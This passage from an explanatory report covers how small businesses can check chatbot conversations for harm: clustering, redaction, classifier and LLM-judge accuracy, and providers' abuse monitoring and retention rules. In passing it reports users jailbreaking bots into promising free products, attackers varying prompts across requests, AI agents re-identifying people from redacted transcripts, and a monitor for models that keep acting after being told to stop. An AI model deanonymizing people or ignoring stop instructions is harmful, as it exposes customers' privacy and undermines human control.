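1. A language model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts conversations with similar numbers in the same group.
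3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. But such systems aren't necessarily safe against deliberate attempts to extract that information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack designed to do so.

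The third step, a minimum group size, causes the trouble for oversight because it removes the single unusual conversation, which may be the one in which a customer came to harm. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic has used Clio this way to find groups of accounts working together to produce spam, although none of their conversations broke the rules on its own.

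*Who's in Charge?*, the study of distorted beliefs whose user ratings came up earlier, shows how the method can still capture rare harms at a large scale. The study covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Models rated each conversation separately, so rare cases counted towards the totals, then grouped and summarised the troubling ones. About 1,100 conversations (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, which is enough to form groups. At the same rate, the invented shop would have one or two a month, too few to group.

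Privacy rules also limited the study to single transcripts. It estimated that about one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, but it couldn't follow a vulnerable person from one chat to the next.

A shop could afford to do this. At the 2024 prices that Tamkin and colleagues give, 2,000 conversations would cost about a dollar. But their estimate assumes groups of 100 conversations, which would give the shop about 20 groups, and the summaries would cover returns and deliveries and leave out its two harmful conversations. The method suits common faults better. If 60 customers a month ask about the returns deadline, their conversations could form a group, but a summary of their questions wouldn't reveal that the bot gave the wrong date. The owner would have to ask the model what deadline the bot gave in each conversation.

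A chatbot vendor could form larger groups by combining conversations from hundreds of shops. But Clio's privacy standard treats details that identify a 15-person business as private. Under that standard, a vendor's summary might report that bots often misquote delivery charges without naming the shops where this happened.

### When redaction hides too little

Customers put personal details into chats without being asked. In 2025, four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI chatbot through two outside companies, Outlier and Alignerr, told Business Insider that they had repeatedly seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta AI allegedly linked to widespread privacy concerns*). They said unredacted details were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients (Fortune, 2025). Meta replied that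 it deliberately limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle any personal information they find (Entrepreneur, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Some of the details were in the users' own messages, so hiding the account name above a transcript wouldn't have removed them.

Even a well-redacted log can identify someone through the details that remain. *Textwash* (2022) found that people reading redacted descriptions could identify the subject only by using outside knowledge, and that this worked mainly when the subject was very famous. Language models that can search the web now have access to a great deal of outside knowledge. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent identified people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, a task that would take a dedicated investigator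 hours.

Anthropic removed identifying details from 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI at work, then published them, and several researchers have tried to identify the people interviewed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) identified 6 people from 24 transcripts that mentioned specific research projects, and Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up to checking.

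Because nobody outside Anthropic knows who the other interviewees were, Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best AI agents identified just under half of these people. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the transcripts whose subjects agents had identified. At least one agent still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing revealing facts with plausible false ones halved the agents' average accuracy, but the false facts would also mislead a reviewer.

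The 85.3% doesn't apply to a typical shop customer. Wen and Li chose people with a public presence, whose interviews describe a career in some detail. A chat about a late parcel may contain almost nothing to search for. A chat with a health-food shop is riskier if the customer mentions an illness, a job and a village. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that patients can be re-identified from medical notes even after explicit identifiers are removed, because other facts in the notes are linked to their identities.

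In a small town, the reviewer may recognize a customer without looking anything up, even after personal details are removed. *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* describes a simulation in which nurses saw updates that left out patients' names. They could usually tell which patient an update concerned, because they knew what each one was waiting for. "With eight patients at my unit, I will understand who that information relates to," one nurse said.

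Shop staff may also recognize customers from the details that remain. A shop assistant who reads that [CUSTOMER-17] runs the riding school and has started taking antidepressants will know who she is. Masking her job as well might not help if the assistant served her last week. For conversations about health, it may be safer for the owner to read them, or to send only the question and the bot's answer to a pharmacist in another town.

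## Do automated classifiers catch more than a human reader?

An owner who reads 100 of the shop's 2,000 conversations and recognises 60% of the harmful replies catches 3% of the month's harmful conversations. A program can check all 2,000, so it can help the owner catch more even if it misses most of the harmful ones. If it flagged only one harmful conversation in ten, and the owner recognised 60% of those, the owner would catch 6%.

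That advantage is worth little if the program also flags hundreds of harmless conversations or can't detect a wrong delivery charge. Tools differ greatly in both respects. No published test appears to compare any of these tools with small-business owners or employees reading the same logs, so any comparison has to combine separate studies.

### Three kinds of tool

Fixed moderation services, such as those run by OpenAI and Microsoft, score each message for the harms on their own lists, which include hate, violence and self-harm. The business can choose how high a score must be to flag a message, but the lists don't include false refund promises.

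A guard model is a language model trained to sort conversations into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Most guard models work from a fixed list of harms, though a few newer ones, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, accept rules the user writes.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, instructed to review conversations. The shop gives it a conversation, the returns policy and the price list, and asks, for example, whether any reply contradicts the policy or the prices. The judge returns a verdict and usually a reason, which makes a flag quicker to check. The owner can change what the judge looks for by editing its instructions, which are written in ordinary English.

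### A test on published failures

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which enough of the conversation was public. More than a third of the 68 involved false or invented information. In about a tenth, the bot lost track of the conversation, and in another tenth, a user got it to break its instructions and, for example, promise free products. The paper also includes a corrected version of each failure, for which GPT-4o drafted harmless replies and people edited them.

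They then ran ten moderation tools and three general models on all 136 conversations. The paper's column of false-positive rates actually gives the share of flags that were wrong (one minus precision). The false-positive rates below are the paper's counts of false alarms divided by the 68 harmless conversations.

| Tool | Kind | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
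| Perspective | Moderation service | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Moderation service | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Mistral Moderation | Moderation service | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Moderation service | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Lakera | Moderation service | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| ShieldGemma | Guard model | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | Guard model | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
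| Granite Guardian | Guard model | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| LLM Guard | Several models and fixed checks | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain's evaluator | General model, ready-made check | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | General model | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The three general models at the bottom had some advantages. They read whole conversations, while most of the other tools looked at one message or one turn at a time. Their instructions described ten hazards that the researchers had derived from these same incidents. Some of the failures, such as those of Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, were famous, so they may have been in the models' training data.

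The test also favored the weaker tools that read single messages, because they saw the users' messages in the harmful conversations but only the bot's replies in the harmless ones. An offensive message from a user could therefore count as a catch but never as a false alarm. A shop that sends both sides of every chat to such a tool should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

### How many flags the shop would get

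Half of the conversations in that test were harmful, compared with two in 2,000 at the invented shop. If GPT-4o kept the same rates there, a month would look like this:

- harmful conversations flagged: 2 × 61/68 ≈ 1.8
- harmless conversations flagged: 1,998 × 5/68 ≈ 147

The owner would get about 149 flags, and fewer than two would be correct, a precision of 1.2%. Checking them at 90 seconds each would take about 3.7 hours. But the flagged conversations would include about twelve times as many harmful ones as 149 conversations picked at random, which would include only 0.15 on average.

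When harm is rare, dividing a tool's recall by its false-positive rate gives roughly how many times as many harmful conversations an owner would find by reading its flags as by reading the same number at random. LLM Guard caught 52 of the 68 failures but also flagged half of the harmless conversations. It would give the shop about 1,030 flags a month, and reading them would turn up only 1.5 times as many harmful conversations as random reading. Azure caught only 33 failures, but its 30 or so flags a month would include about one harmful conversation, 32 times as many as a random 30. Azure would be better for an owner with little time.

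These estimates are based on very few cases. Five false alarms in 68 are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%, which would mean 50 to 330 false alarms a month for GPT-4o.

The rates could also differ in ordinary traffic. The harmless conversations in the test kept the original users' messages, many of them provocative, so routine questions about parcels should cause fewer false alarms. Recall would probably fall too, because the failures in the test were striking enough to become public, and an error like a wrong returns deadline is easier to miss.

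The number of flags also depends on how broadly the instructions define a problem. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges check 45 people's everyday chats with ChatGPT and Claude for fourteen kinds of problem, including flattery and overconfidence. About two-thirds of conversations had at least one flagged reply. The judges flagged about 44% of replies overall, and 69% in conversations about physical health. The owner of a health-food shop who used the same instructions would still have to read most of the log.

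Most of those flags concerned minor problems. Of the warnings they rated, users called 67% helpful. This suggests that people without training can make sense of a flag that comes with a reason, though it doesn't mean that 67% of the warnings were correct.

Precision also rises quickly if problems are more common than the invented 0.1%. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), human labellers found errors in 17.4% of replies in 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots. Many of those errors would be too small to count as harmful. But if 17.4% of the shop's conversations contained something the owner wanted to fix, GPT-4o's rates would give about 430 flags a month, and 72% of them would be right.

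### Results for newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all three general models in that test. Liu and colleagues tested several of their successors on 200 replies governed by more than one company rule. In a typical case, the rules might allow a bot to describe a product's ingredients but forbid advice about the customer's own health. Human labellers called 115 of the replies wrong and 85 right.

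The last column applies each judge's rates to the shop, treating each conversation as a single reply.

| Judge | Wrong replies flagged | Right replies flagged | Flags a month at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 115 (100%) | 38 (45%) | About 895 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 (86%) | 10 (12%) | About 237 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 (83%) | 19 (22%) | About 448 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 (72%) | 2 (2%) | About 48 |

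GPT-5.5 missed none of the wrong replies but would flag nearly half the log for the owner to read. Claude Opus 4.7 missed more than a quarter of them and would flag 48 conversations. Real enquiries are usually simpler than these test cases, so all four models would probably raise fewer false alarms on them. Still, the owner could have many times more conversations to read with one model than with another, and a stronger model won't necessarily flag fewer. Owners would do well to try two or three models on logs where they already know which replies were wrong.

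Guard models seem to have fallen further behind general-purpose models. *StepGuard* (2026) tested both kinds on records of AI agents carrying out tasks, some of them unsafely. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 84% for whole records, compared with 19% for the guard model Qwen3Guard and 16% for Llama Guard 3. The gap may be smaller for a shop, because those records are unlike chats about refunds and neither guard model was designed mainly to judge an agent's actions.

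A shop whose customers don't write in English should be more cautious about relying on a classifier. *Schützen* (2026) compared automatic labels with human ones for replies in German and Bulgarian. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 90% of German replies and 86% of Bulgarian ones, but most replies were safe, so a classifier can agree with people often while missing many unsafe ones. Its average recall for safe and unsafe replies was 61% in German and 58% in Bulgarian, and calling everything safe would score 50%. Llama Guard 4 scored 50.1% on the same measure in Bulgarian, despite an overall accuracy of 88%.

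### What a tool misses without the business's facts

Like any outside reader, a tool needs the shop's own facts to spot a wrong price or refund period. Le Jeune and colleagues say moderation tools miss misinformation partly because they lack a trusted source of facts and each company's own rules. An LLM judge can use both, but somebody has to supply them and keep them current. To check whether a particular customer was owed a refund, it would also need the order record.

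Giving an AI classifier the whole company policy may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a company's full set of rules, it caught 26% of the wrong replies. When they instead gave it a short note for each case on what the reply had to include and avoid, it caught 70%, and its false-positive rate rose only from 2% to 5%. An owner can't write a note for every conversation but could write one for each common topic. The note on returns might give the deadline, say who pays the postage and list what the bot must not promise.

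Asking a model about one rule at a time can also help. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models AI-written conversations and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. With about 16 independent rules, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set in 54% of cases. When the policy also contained exceptions and conditions, that fell to 35%, but asking about each rule separately raised it to 52%. The gain was much larger for the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, from 2% to 42%. An exact match is a stricter test than a shop needs, because each case had about six broken rules and an owner would want to see a conversation with even one. But returns policies are full of exceptions, such as those for sale items or opened packets, and models seem to struggle with these.

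Some errors are visible only when a reply is read with the earlier messages. In one scenario from a coffee brand's ordering bot, the customer has drinks in the basket, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order. An automated judge that checks only the last reply for politeness will pass a cheerful confirmation, even if the drinks contain dairy.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied that bot using simulated customers. In 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automatic pass-or-fail check flagged no conversations. The check failed a conversation only if the bot crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule, and it didn't use the LLM judge's scores.

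The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of the 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the basket or the confirmation step. But the researchers had given it only three categories, for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under tone of voice. An owner who buys a tool with a reassuring pass mark should find out what can make a conversation fail, and read some of the judge's notes.

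### Why a judge may share the chatbot's errors

If the judge and the chatbot run on the same model, the error that led to a bad reply can also lead the judge to approve it. A model that wrongly calls a herbal remedy safe with blood thinners is likely to make the same mistake in either role. Elangovan and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Claude model to check ChatGPT and a GPT model to check Claude. Models from different companies are still trained on much of the same text, so a judge from a second provider won't catch every shared mistake.

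Both models will also repeat an error in the documents they rely on. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. GPT-5.4 saw the same passages that the chatbot had used. It gave the replies an average of 1.67 out of 2 for sticking to those passages, close to the raters' 1.63. It gave them 1.44 for correctness, while the raters gave 1.24, and agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.144). A judge this lenient could easily approve a faithful quotation from a returns policy that is out of date or gives customers less than the law does.

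### A cheap filter before an expensive judge

An LLM judge costs more to run than a simple classifier, so larger companies often use the classifier to decide what the judge reads. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind that they built at Microsoft. It looks for eight chatbot behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, or promising always to agree with the user.

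1. As in Clio, software turns each reply into a list of numbers.
2. A simple statistical classifier for each behaviour scores those numbers. The researchers set its threshold so that it passed on at least 90% of the true cases in their development data.
3. An LLM judge reads only the replies that the classifier passes on. It checks each one three times and takes the majority verdict.
4. The system flags a reply only if the classifier and the judge agree.

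On human-labelled replies, the combined system had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, averaged over the eight behaviours. The judge alone had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, the filter reduced calls to the judge by 97.1%. If the shop's bot gives three replies per conversation, checking 2,000 conversations for all eight behaviours would take 48,000 calls without the filter and about 1,400 with it, not counting the repeat checks.

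The accuracy figures depend on a single human annotator, and the labelled replies came from prompts written to elicit the eight behaviours. On real conversations, the researchers checked only replies that the system had flagged, so they could estimate its precision but not its recall. Precision was about 97% for a small set of chats linked to delusions and 76% for chats with a companion bot, where role-play seemed to cause confusion. The simple classifier alone flagged 3% of replies in WildChat and 38% in a larger set of the delusion-related chats, so the same detector can create very different workloads.

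The system scores replies without classifying the customer's messages, which protects privacy but leaves out facts that can make a reply harmful. It would give a reply about slimming tablets the same score even if the customer had said she was 15. For this reason, Akpinar and colleagues treat any single flag as a sign of risk rather than proof of harm.

Few of the eight behaviours matter to a bot that tracks parcels, though a phone agent that recommended a supplement by saying "I take this one myself" would be claiming a human experience it hasn't had. A shop couldn't build a filter like Microsoft's, which was trained on tens of thousands of artificial replies. A chatbot vendor could, and it would save far more than a shop would. A shop with only 2,000 conversations a month can usually afford to have the judge read them all.

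### Reading the flags and a small random sample

Human reviewers and LLM judges make partly different mistakes, which is the main argument for using both. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) comes closest to comparing them directly. At Meta, a human reviewer and an LLM judge separately assessed conversations with chatbots that answer from each merchant's own catalogue and policies. When they disagreed, a stronger reviewer saw both verdicts and decided.

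The judge alone correctly assessed whether the customer's task had been completed 76% of the time for one chatbot, compared with 68% for the first reviewer alone and 82% for the full process. For a second chatbot, the figures were 75%, 75% and 82%. The gain may come partly from the stronger reviewer, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The reviewers were also regularly tested and were assessing task completion, so the result doesn't show how well a shop owner would find harm. But a shop could copy the process, with an employee as first reader and the owner settling disagreements.

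The same paper shows why a business has to keep checking its judge. Meta's judge had been in use for over a year when the company first audited it against independent human labels. On failures caused by the chatbot itself, the judge's recall minus its false-positive rate was −0.02, no better than guessing. After repeated audits and corrections, that difference rose to 0.55.

Singh and Purwar (2026) give similar advice in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, based on phone agents in telecoms and retail. They favour using an LLM to judge large numbers of calls and leaving questions that depend on context to people.

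The simplest combination for the shop is to read every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. Under the two-hours-a-week plan described earlier, the owner reads 240 conversations a month, so after the 149 that GPT-4o flags, there is time for 91 unflagged ones. The table's assumptions are again two harmful conversations a month and an owner who recognises 60% of them.

| Which 240 conversations the owner reads | Share of harmful conversations caught | At least one caught in a month |
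| --- | --- | --- |
| All at random | 7% | 14% |
| Complaints, risky topics and a few others, if half the harm is on risky topics | 25% | 44% |
| 149 flags from a tool with 90% recall, and 91 others | 54% | 79% |
| 149 flags from a tool with 26% recall, and 91 others | 18% | 32% |

The bottom row uses the recall of Gemini 3 Flash with a company's full policy. A tool with recall that low does worse than a sensible list of risky topics, which costs nothing. The figures also assume that the owner is as likely to recognise a flagged error as any other. The judge's reason for flagging a reply might help the owner, but both may tend to miss the same polite, plausible errors.

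Of the conversations the owner reads, only the random sample can show what the tool missed. Counting flags can't do it. In principle, a shop could work out prevalence from the share of conversations flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

GPT-4o would flag 7.4% of the shop's conversations. Using GPT-4o's measured false-positive rate of 7.35%, the formula gives the correct prevalence of 0.1%. If the false-positive rate were 7%, the formula would give 0.5%, and if it were 8%, the result would be below zero. No shop can measure a false-positive rate that precisely. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the formula can't recover the true rate when a tool flags nothing, as happened in the coffee brand's check.

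The random sample won't find many isolated errors either. Even if the owner checks 1,092 unflagged conversations over a year and finds no errors, the tool could still be missing eight or nine a month. The sample is much better at finding an error repeated across many conversations, such as a wrong returns deadline that the tool hasn't flagged. The owner can then add the right deadline to the judge's instructions.

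Without that sample, the tool may make people less careful. Some of the chatbot users studied by Elangovan and colleagues said they felt more comfortable trusting replies that the tool had not flagged. An owner who reads only flags could start to think of the other 1,851 conversations as checked. The owner could better judge how far to trust unflagged conversations by running the doctored ones described earlier through the tool as well as past an employee.

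### What it costs and who can set it up

Running the judge is cheap at this scale. Each case in *SafePyramid*, including its conversation and policy, averaged 1,600 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for plain rules and 2,800 for rules with exceptions. At that length, 2,000 conversations a month total 3.2 to 5.6 million tokens. If the price were $3 per million tokens, reading them would cost about $10 to $17. The judge's written reasoning would add to that, and asking about 16 rules separately would take 32,000 calls instead of 2,000. Even so, the owner's time checking flags would often cost more than the model.

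A business that runs a guard model itself pays no charge per message, but it needs suitable hardware and someone to maintain it. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and compares it with guard models that have 7 to 27 billion. The smaller model should run on modest equipment, but it still screens for general harms and wouldn't have the shop's prices to check against.

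Setting up a judge takes less programming than it used to, though someone still has to export the logs, send them to the model and collect the verdicts. A chatbot vendor may offer this as a feature. Writing good instructions for the judge takes more judgement. Elangovan and colleagues tried ten versions of the instructions on 100 conversations that they had labelled themselves. With the best version, the judge matched their labels on whether there was a problem in 75% of conversations, compared with 71% for a second person.

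*LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of fast guard models such as DynaGuard shifted by up to 7.4 percentage points when the same rules appeared in a different order. An owner who edits the instructions, or whose vendor switches to a new model, should therefore run the judge again on a few dozen conversations with known answers. The owner can label these in an afternoon, using knowledge of the shop that an outside AI specialist would have to ask for.

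## What does the model provider monitor, and what does it leave to the business?

The company that runs a chatbot's model may already use a classifier to score its conversations, even if the shop never sets one up. Providers call this abuse monitoring and use it to find people who break their policies, such as fraudsters or people planning cyberattacks. A polite reply that gives the wrong refund deadline doesn't look like misuse, so the provider is unlikely to notice it.

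### From a classifier score to a suspension

The most detailed description comes from Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Its monitoring has four stages.

1. Classifiers score users' messages and the model's replies for harmful content and rate how severe it is.
2. Other software looks for patterns in the customer's traffic. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the abuse score. So do signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.
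3. A language model may review a sample of the flagged content. If it isn't confident enough, an authorised Microsoft employee may read the text, after a manager approves the access.
4. If the review confirms that abuse has passed a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who don't fix it, or whose abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

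The "customer" here is whoever holds the Azure account. That may be the shop, its web designer or a chatbot vendor.

Azure also has a content filter. According to Microsoft, it checks messages and replies in real time for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks those that exceed thresholds the Azure customer can adjust. The filter protects a shop's customers more than abuse monitoring does, because it can stop a reply before anyone reads it.

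Abuse monitoring is slower and depends largely on repetition. The invented shop's bot would give unsafe help concerning self-harm about once every four and a half months, assuming three replies per conversation and the rate Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT. Even if a classifier scored that reply correctly, Microsoft would probably not email anyone about a single case.

### Google's and Amazon's rules

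Google Cloud follows a similar sequence for most of its own models. If its classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigating, Google may log the customer's prompts, and authorised employees may read them and contact the customer. Customers who don't deal with the problem can lose access. Companies with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default. Most small businesses are probably on the standard online terms, which don't include that exemption, so Google's staff may be able to read their flagged prompts.

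Google also offers its Gemini models through a separate service for developers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists what the company's software scans for there, including hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Staff may review a project that repeatedly looks suspicious. They may then email the customer, limit use or suspend access, and the customer can appeal a suspension.

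Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. Whether AWS keeps conversations depends on the model, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable models, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what classifiers flag. AWS doesn't share this content with Anthropic. Most models on Bedrock don't require human review, and AWS keeps no conversations for some, such as Claude Opus 4.8, according to its *Data retention*.

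The company that built a model may see none of a shop's conversations. Microsoft, for example, doesn't make its customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Google Cloud's arrangement for Claude is less clear. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says retained data stays within the cloud company's environment, but Google Cloud requires Fable 5 customers to share their retained data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

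This arrangement also limits providers' main advantage over a shop, which is that they can see across businesses. Someone who spread an attack over Anthropic's own service and Amazon's could look like a different, smaller user to each company.

### How long providers keep conversations

OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, under its terms as of November 2026. The logs can include prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI may keep them longer to comply with the law or to protect its services or other people from harm.

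| Where the shop or vendor buys the model | What the company keeps for abuse monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | Prompts and replies from its most capable models, at least 30 days. Flagged content from any model, up to 2 years |
| Google's Gemini service for developers | Prompts, replies and any context sent with them, 55 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation, up to 90 days |
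| Google Cloud, outside models it calls "Advanced AI", including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and replies, up to 30 days |
| AWS | Flagged traffic for most OpenAI models and all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, up to 30 days |

Some businesses don't want a provider to keep their customers' messages even for a month. They can ask OpenAI for zero data retention, which means it doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. They can instead ask for a milder option called modified abuse monitoring. Both options keep nearly all customer content out of the logs, though OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse.

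Both options require OpenAI's approval and make the customer responsible for its users' compliance with OpenAI's policies and for any moderation or reporting the law requires. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* already holds all developers responsible for their users' lawful use, so the main practical loss is that OpenAI's staff can't normally go back and read a suspicious conversation. After notifying the customer in writing, OpenAI can still withdraw the exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

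Microsoft also lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, but warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. Automated checks can continue, and if they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

Zero data retention applies only to the provider's copy. The shop's transcripts can still be stored in the vendor's dashboard, where the owner can read them for as long as the shop's settings and privacy law allow. The provider's logs are also not a backup for an owner who has deleted a transcript. AWS, for example, may keep a reply for safety review, but the customer can't retrieve it.

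### Did Anthropic drop its 30-day rule?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, even for customers who otherwise had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that criminals sometimes use stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behaviour.

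In September, Willing (2026) reported in the trade press that only eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and only until a new monitoring system was ready. The article, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, nevertheless described Anthropic as backing away from the rule after businesses objected.

Anthropic has relaxed its data retention rule for some customers. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum of 30 days for every Fable and Mythos model, including Fable 5.2, released that month. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable with zero data retention "for their own internal business applications". For those on Bedrock, AWS gives 31 December 2026 as the end date for this exception. Anthropic's technical documentation also rules out zero data retention for these models unless Anthropic expressly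 authorises it.

A chatbot that talks to the public is not an internal application, so a shop that used Fable to run one would normally be subject to the 30-day data retention. A shop that gets its chatbot from a vendor could be an exception, because Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer zero data retention to eligible business customers.

Many shops won't need to think about this, because a bot that answers questions about deliveries rarely needs Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic normally deletes inputs and outputs for other Claude models within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

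Flagged conversations raise more privacy concerns because Anthropic may keep them for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It may keep the conversations that long even for businesses with zero data retention. If a classifier wrongly flags a health-food shop customer's question about an overdose as dangerous, Anthropic could still hold that conversation long after the shop has deleted its own copy.

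### Monitoring without the provider's staff reading the content

Zero data retention makes it hard to notice misuse that builds up over several conversations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example from Axios in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest IT worker, and a system that checks each request separately and then discards it can't connect the questions.

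OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that conversations stay in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software looks for patterns across related conversations. When it finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but none of the content. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can show OpenAI the conversation when appealing a decision.

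In August, OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers. Its November documentation lists the system among the retention options, but customers must meet extra technical requirements. They must also set up their own storage if they want to keep zero data retention.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026, works in a similar way. Customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud account, and their own staff receive the alerts. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks, which already have people trained to review sensitive records.

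Both systems move human review from the provider to the customer. That suits a bank with a security team, but an alert about a possible cyberattack would be little use to a five-person shop. Few shops are likely to use either system directly, but a chatbot vendor might, and its staff would have to decide which alerts were real.

### What each company can catch

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives a good idea of what providers look for. Its examples include illegal activity, attempts to get around safety protections, violations of privacy, fraud and child sexual abuse. None of the providers described here promises in its monitoring rules to check whether replies are accurate. AWS tells customers that they are responsible for the content they generate with Bedrock.

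The provider may receive part of the shop's refund policy, because many bots send the relevant passage to the model along with the customer's question. But abuse monitoring isn't designed to check the reply against that passage.

The table compares the three companies that may handle a conversation. The provider column is based mainly on published rules. The vendor column describes what a vendor with access to its shops' conversations could do, which may be more than most vendors do.

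| Harm | Model provider | Chatbot vendor | Owner reading logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse, or encouragement of self-harm | May block the reply, or count it towards a pattern | Could search for it across shops | Usually recognises it in a conversation they open |
| Wrong price, refund or promise | No promised check | Could check replies against the shop's documents | Best placed to spot it |
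| Wrong medical or legal advice | No promised check of accuracy | Could check it against answers from a professional | Often misses it |
| One customer's details given to another | Unlikely to notice a single accident | Could scan for it | Can spot it if the log still shows names |
| Jailbreaks and attempted fraud | Looks for them | Could compare attempts across shops | Sees only attempts on the shop's own bot |
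| Misuse spread over many businesses | Looks for it within its own traffic | Sees only its own customers | Can't see it |
| A stolen login or access key | May detect unusual traffic | May notice a jump in usage | Might notice a higher bill |
| Worse answers for some groups | No promised check | Could compare groups | Very unlikely to notice |

The provider and the owner catch few of the same problems. The provider is best at detecting misuse across many accounts, which the owner can't see, and worst at detecting errors about prices and promises, which the owner knows best. Medical and legal errors are the most worrying, because a shop can't rely on any of the three to catch them unless someone arranges a check.

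OpenAI also runs a system that looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. The company's announcement of Private Safety Processing gives the example of an AI that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. This could matter to a shop whose bot can cancel orders or issue refunds. However, the system covers only requests sent through OpenAI's Responses interface, so it does not protect a bot built on the older Chat Completions interface. An owner would have to ask the vendor which interface the bot uses.

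### What the vendor sees and can offer

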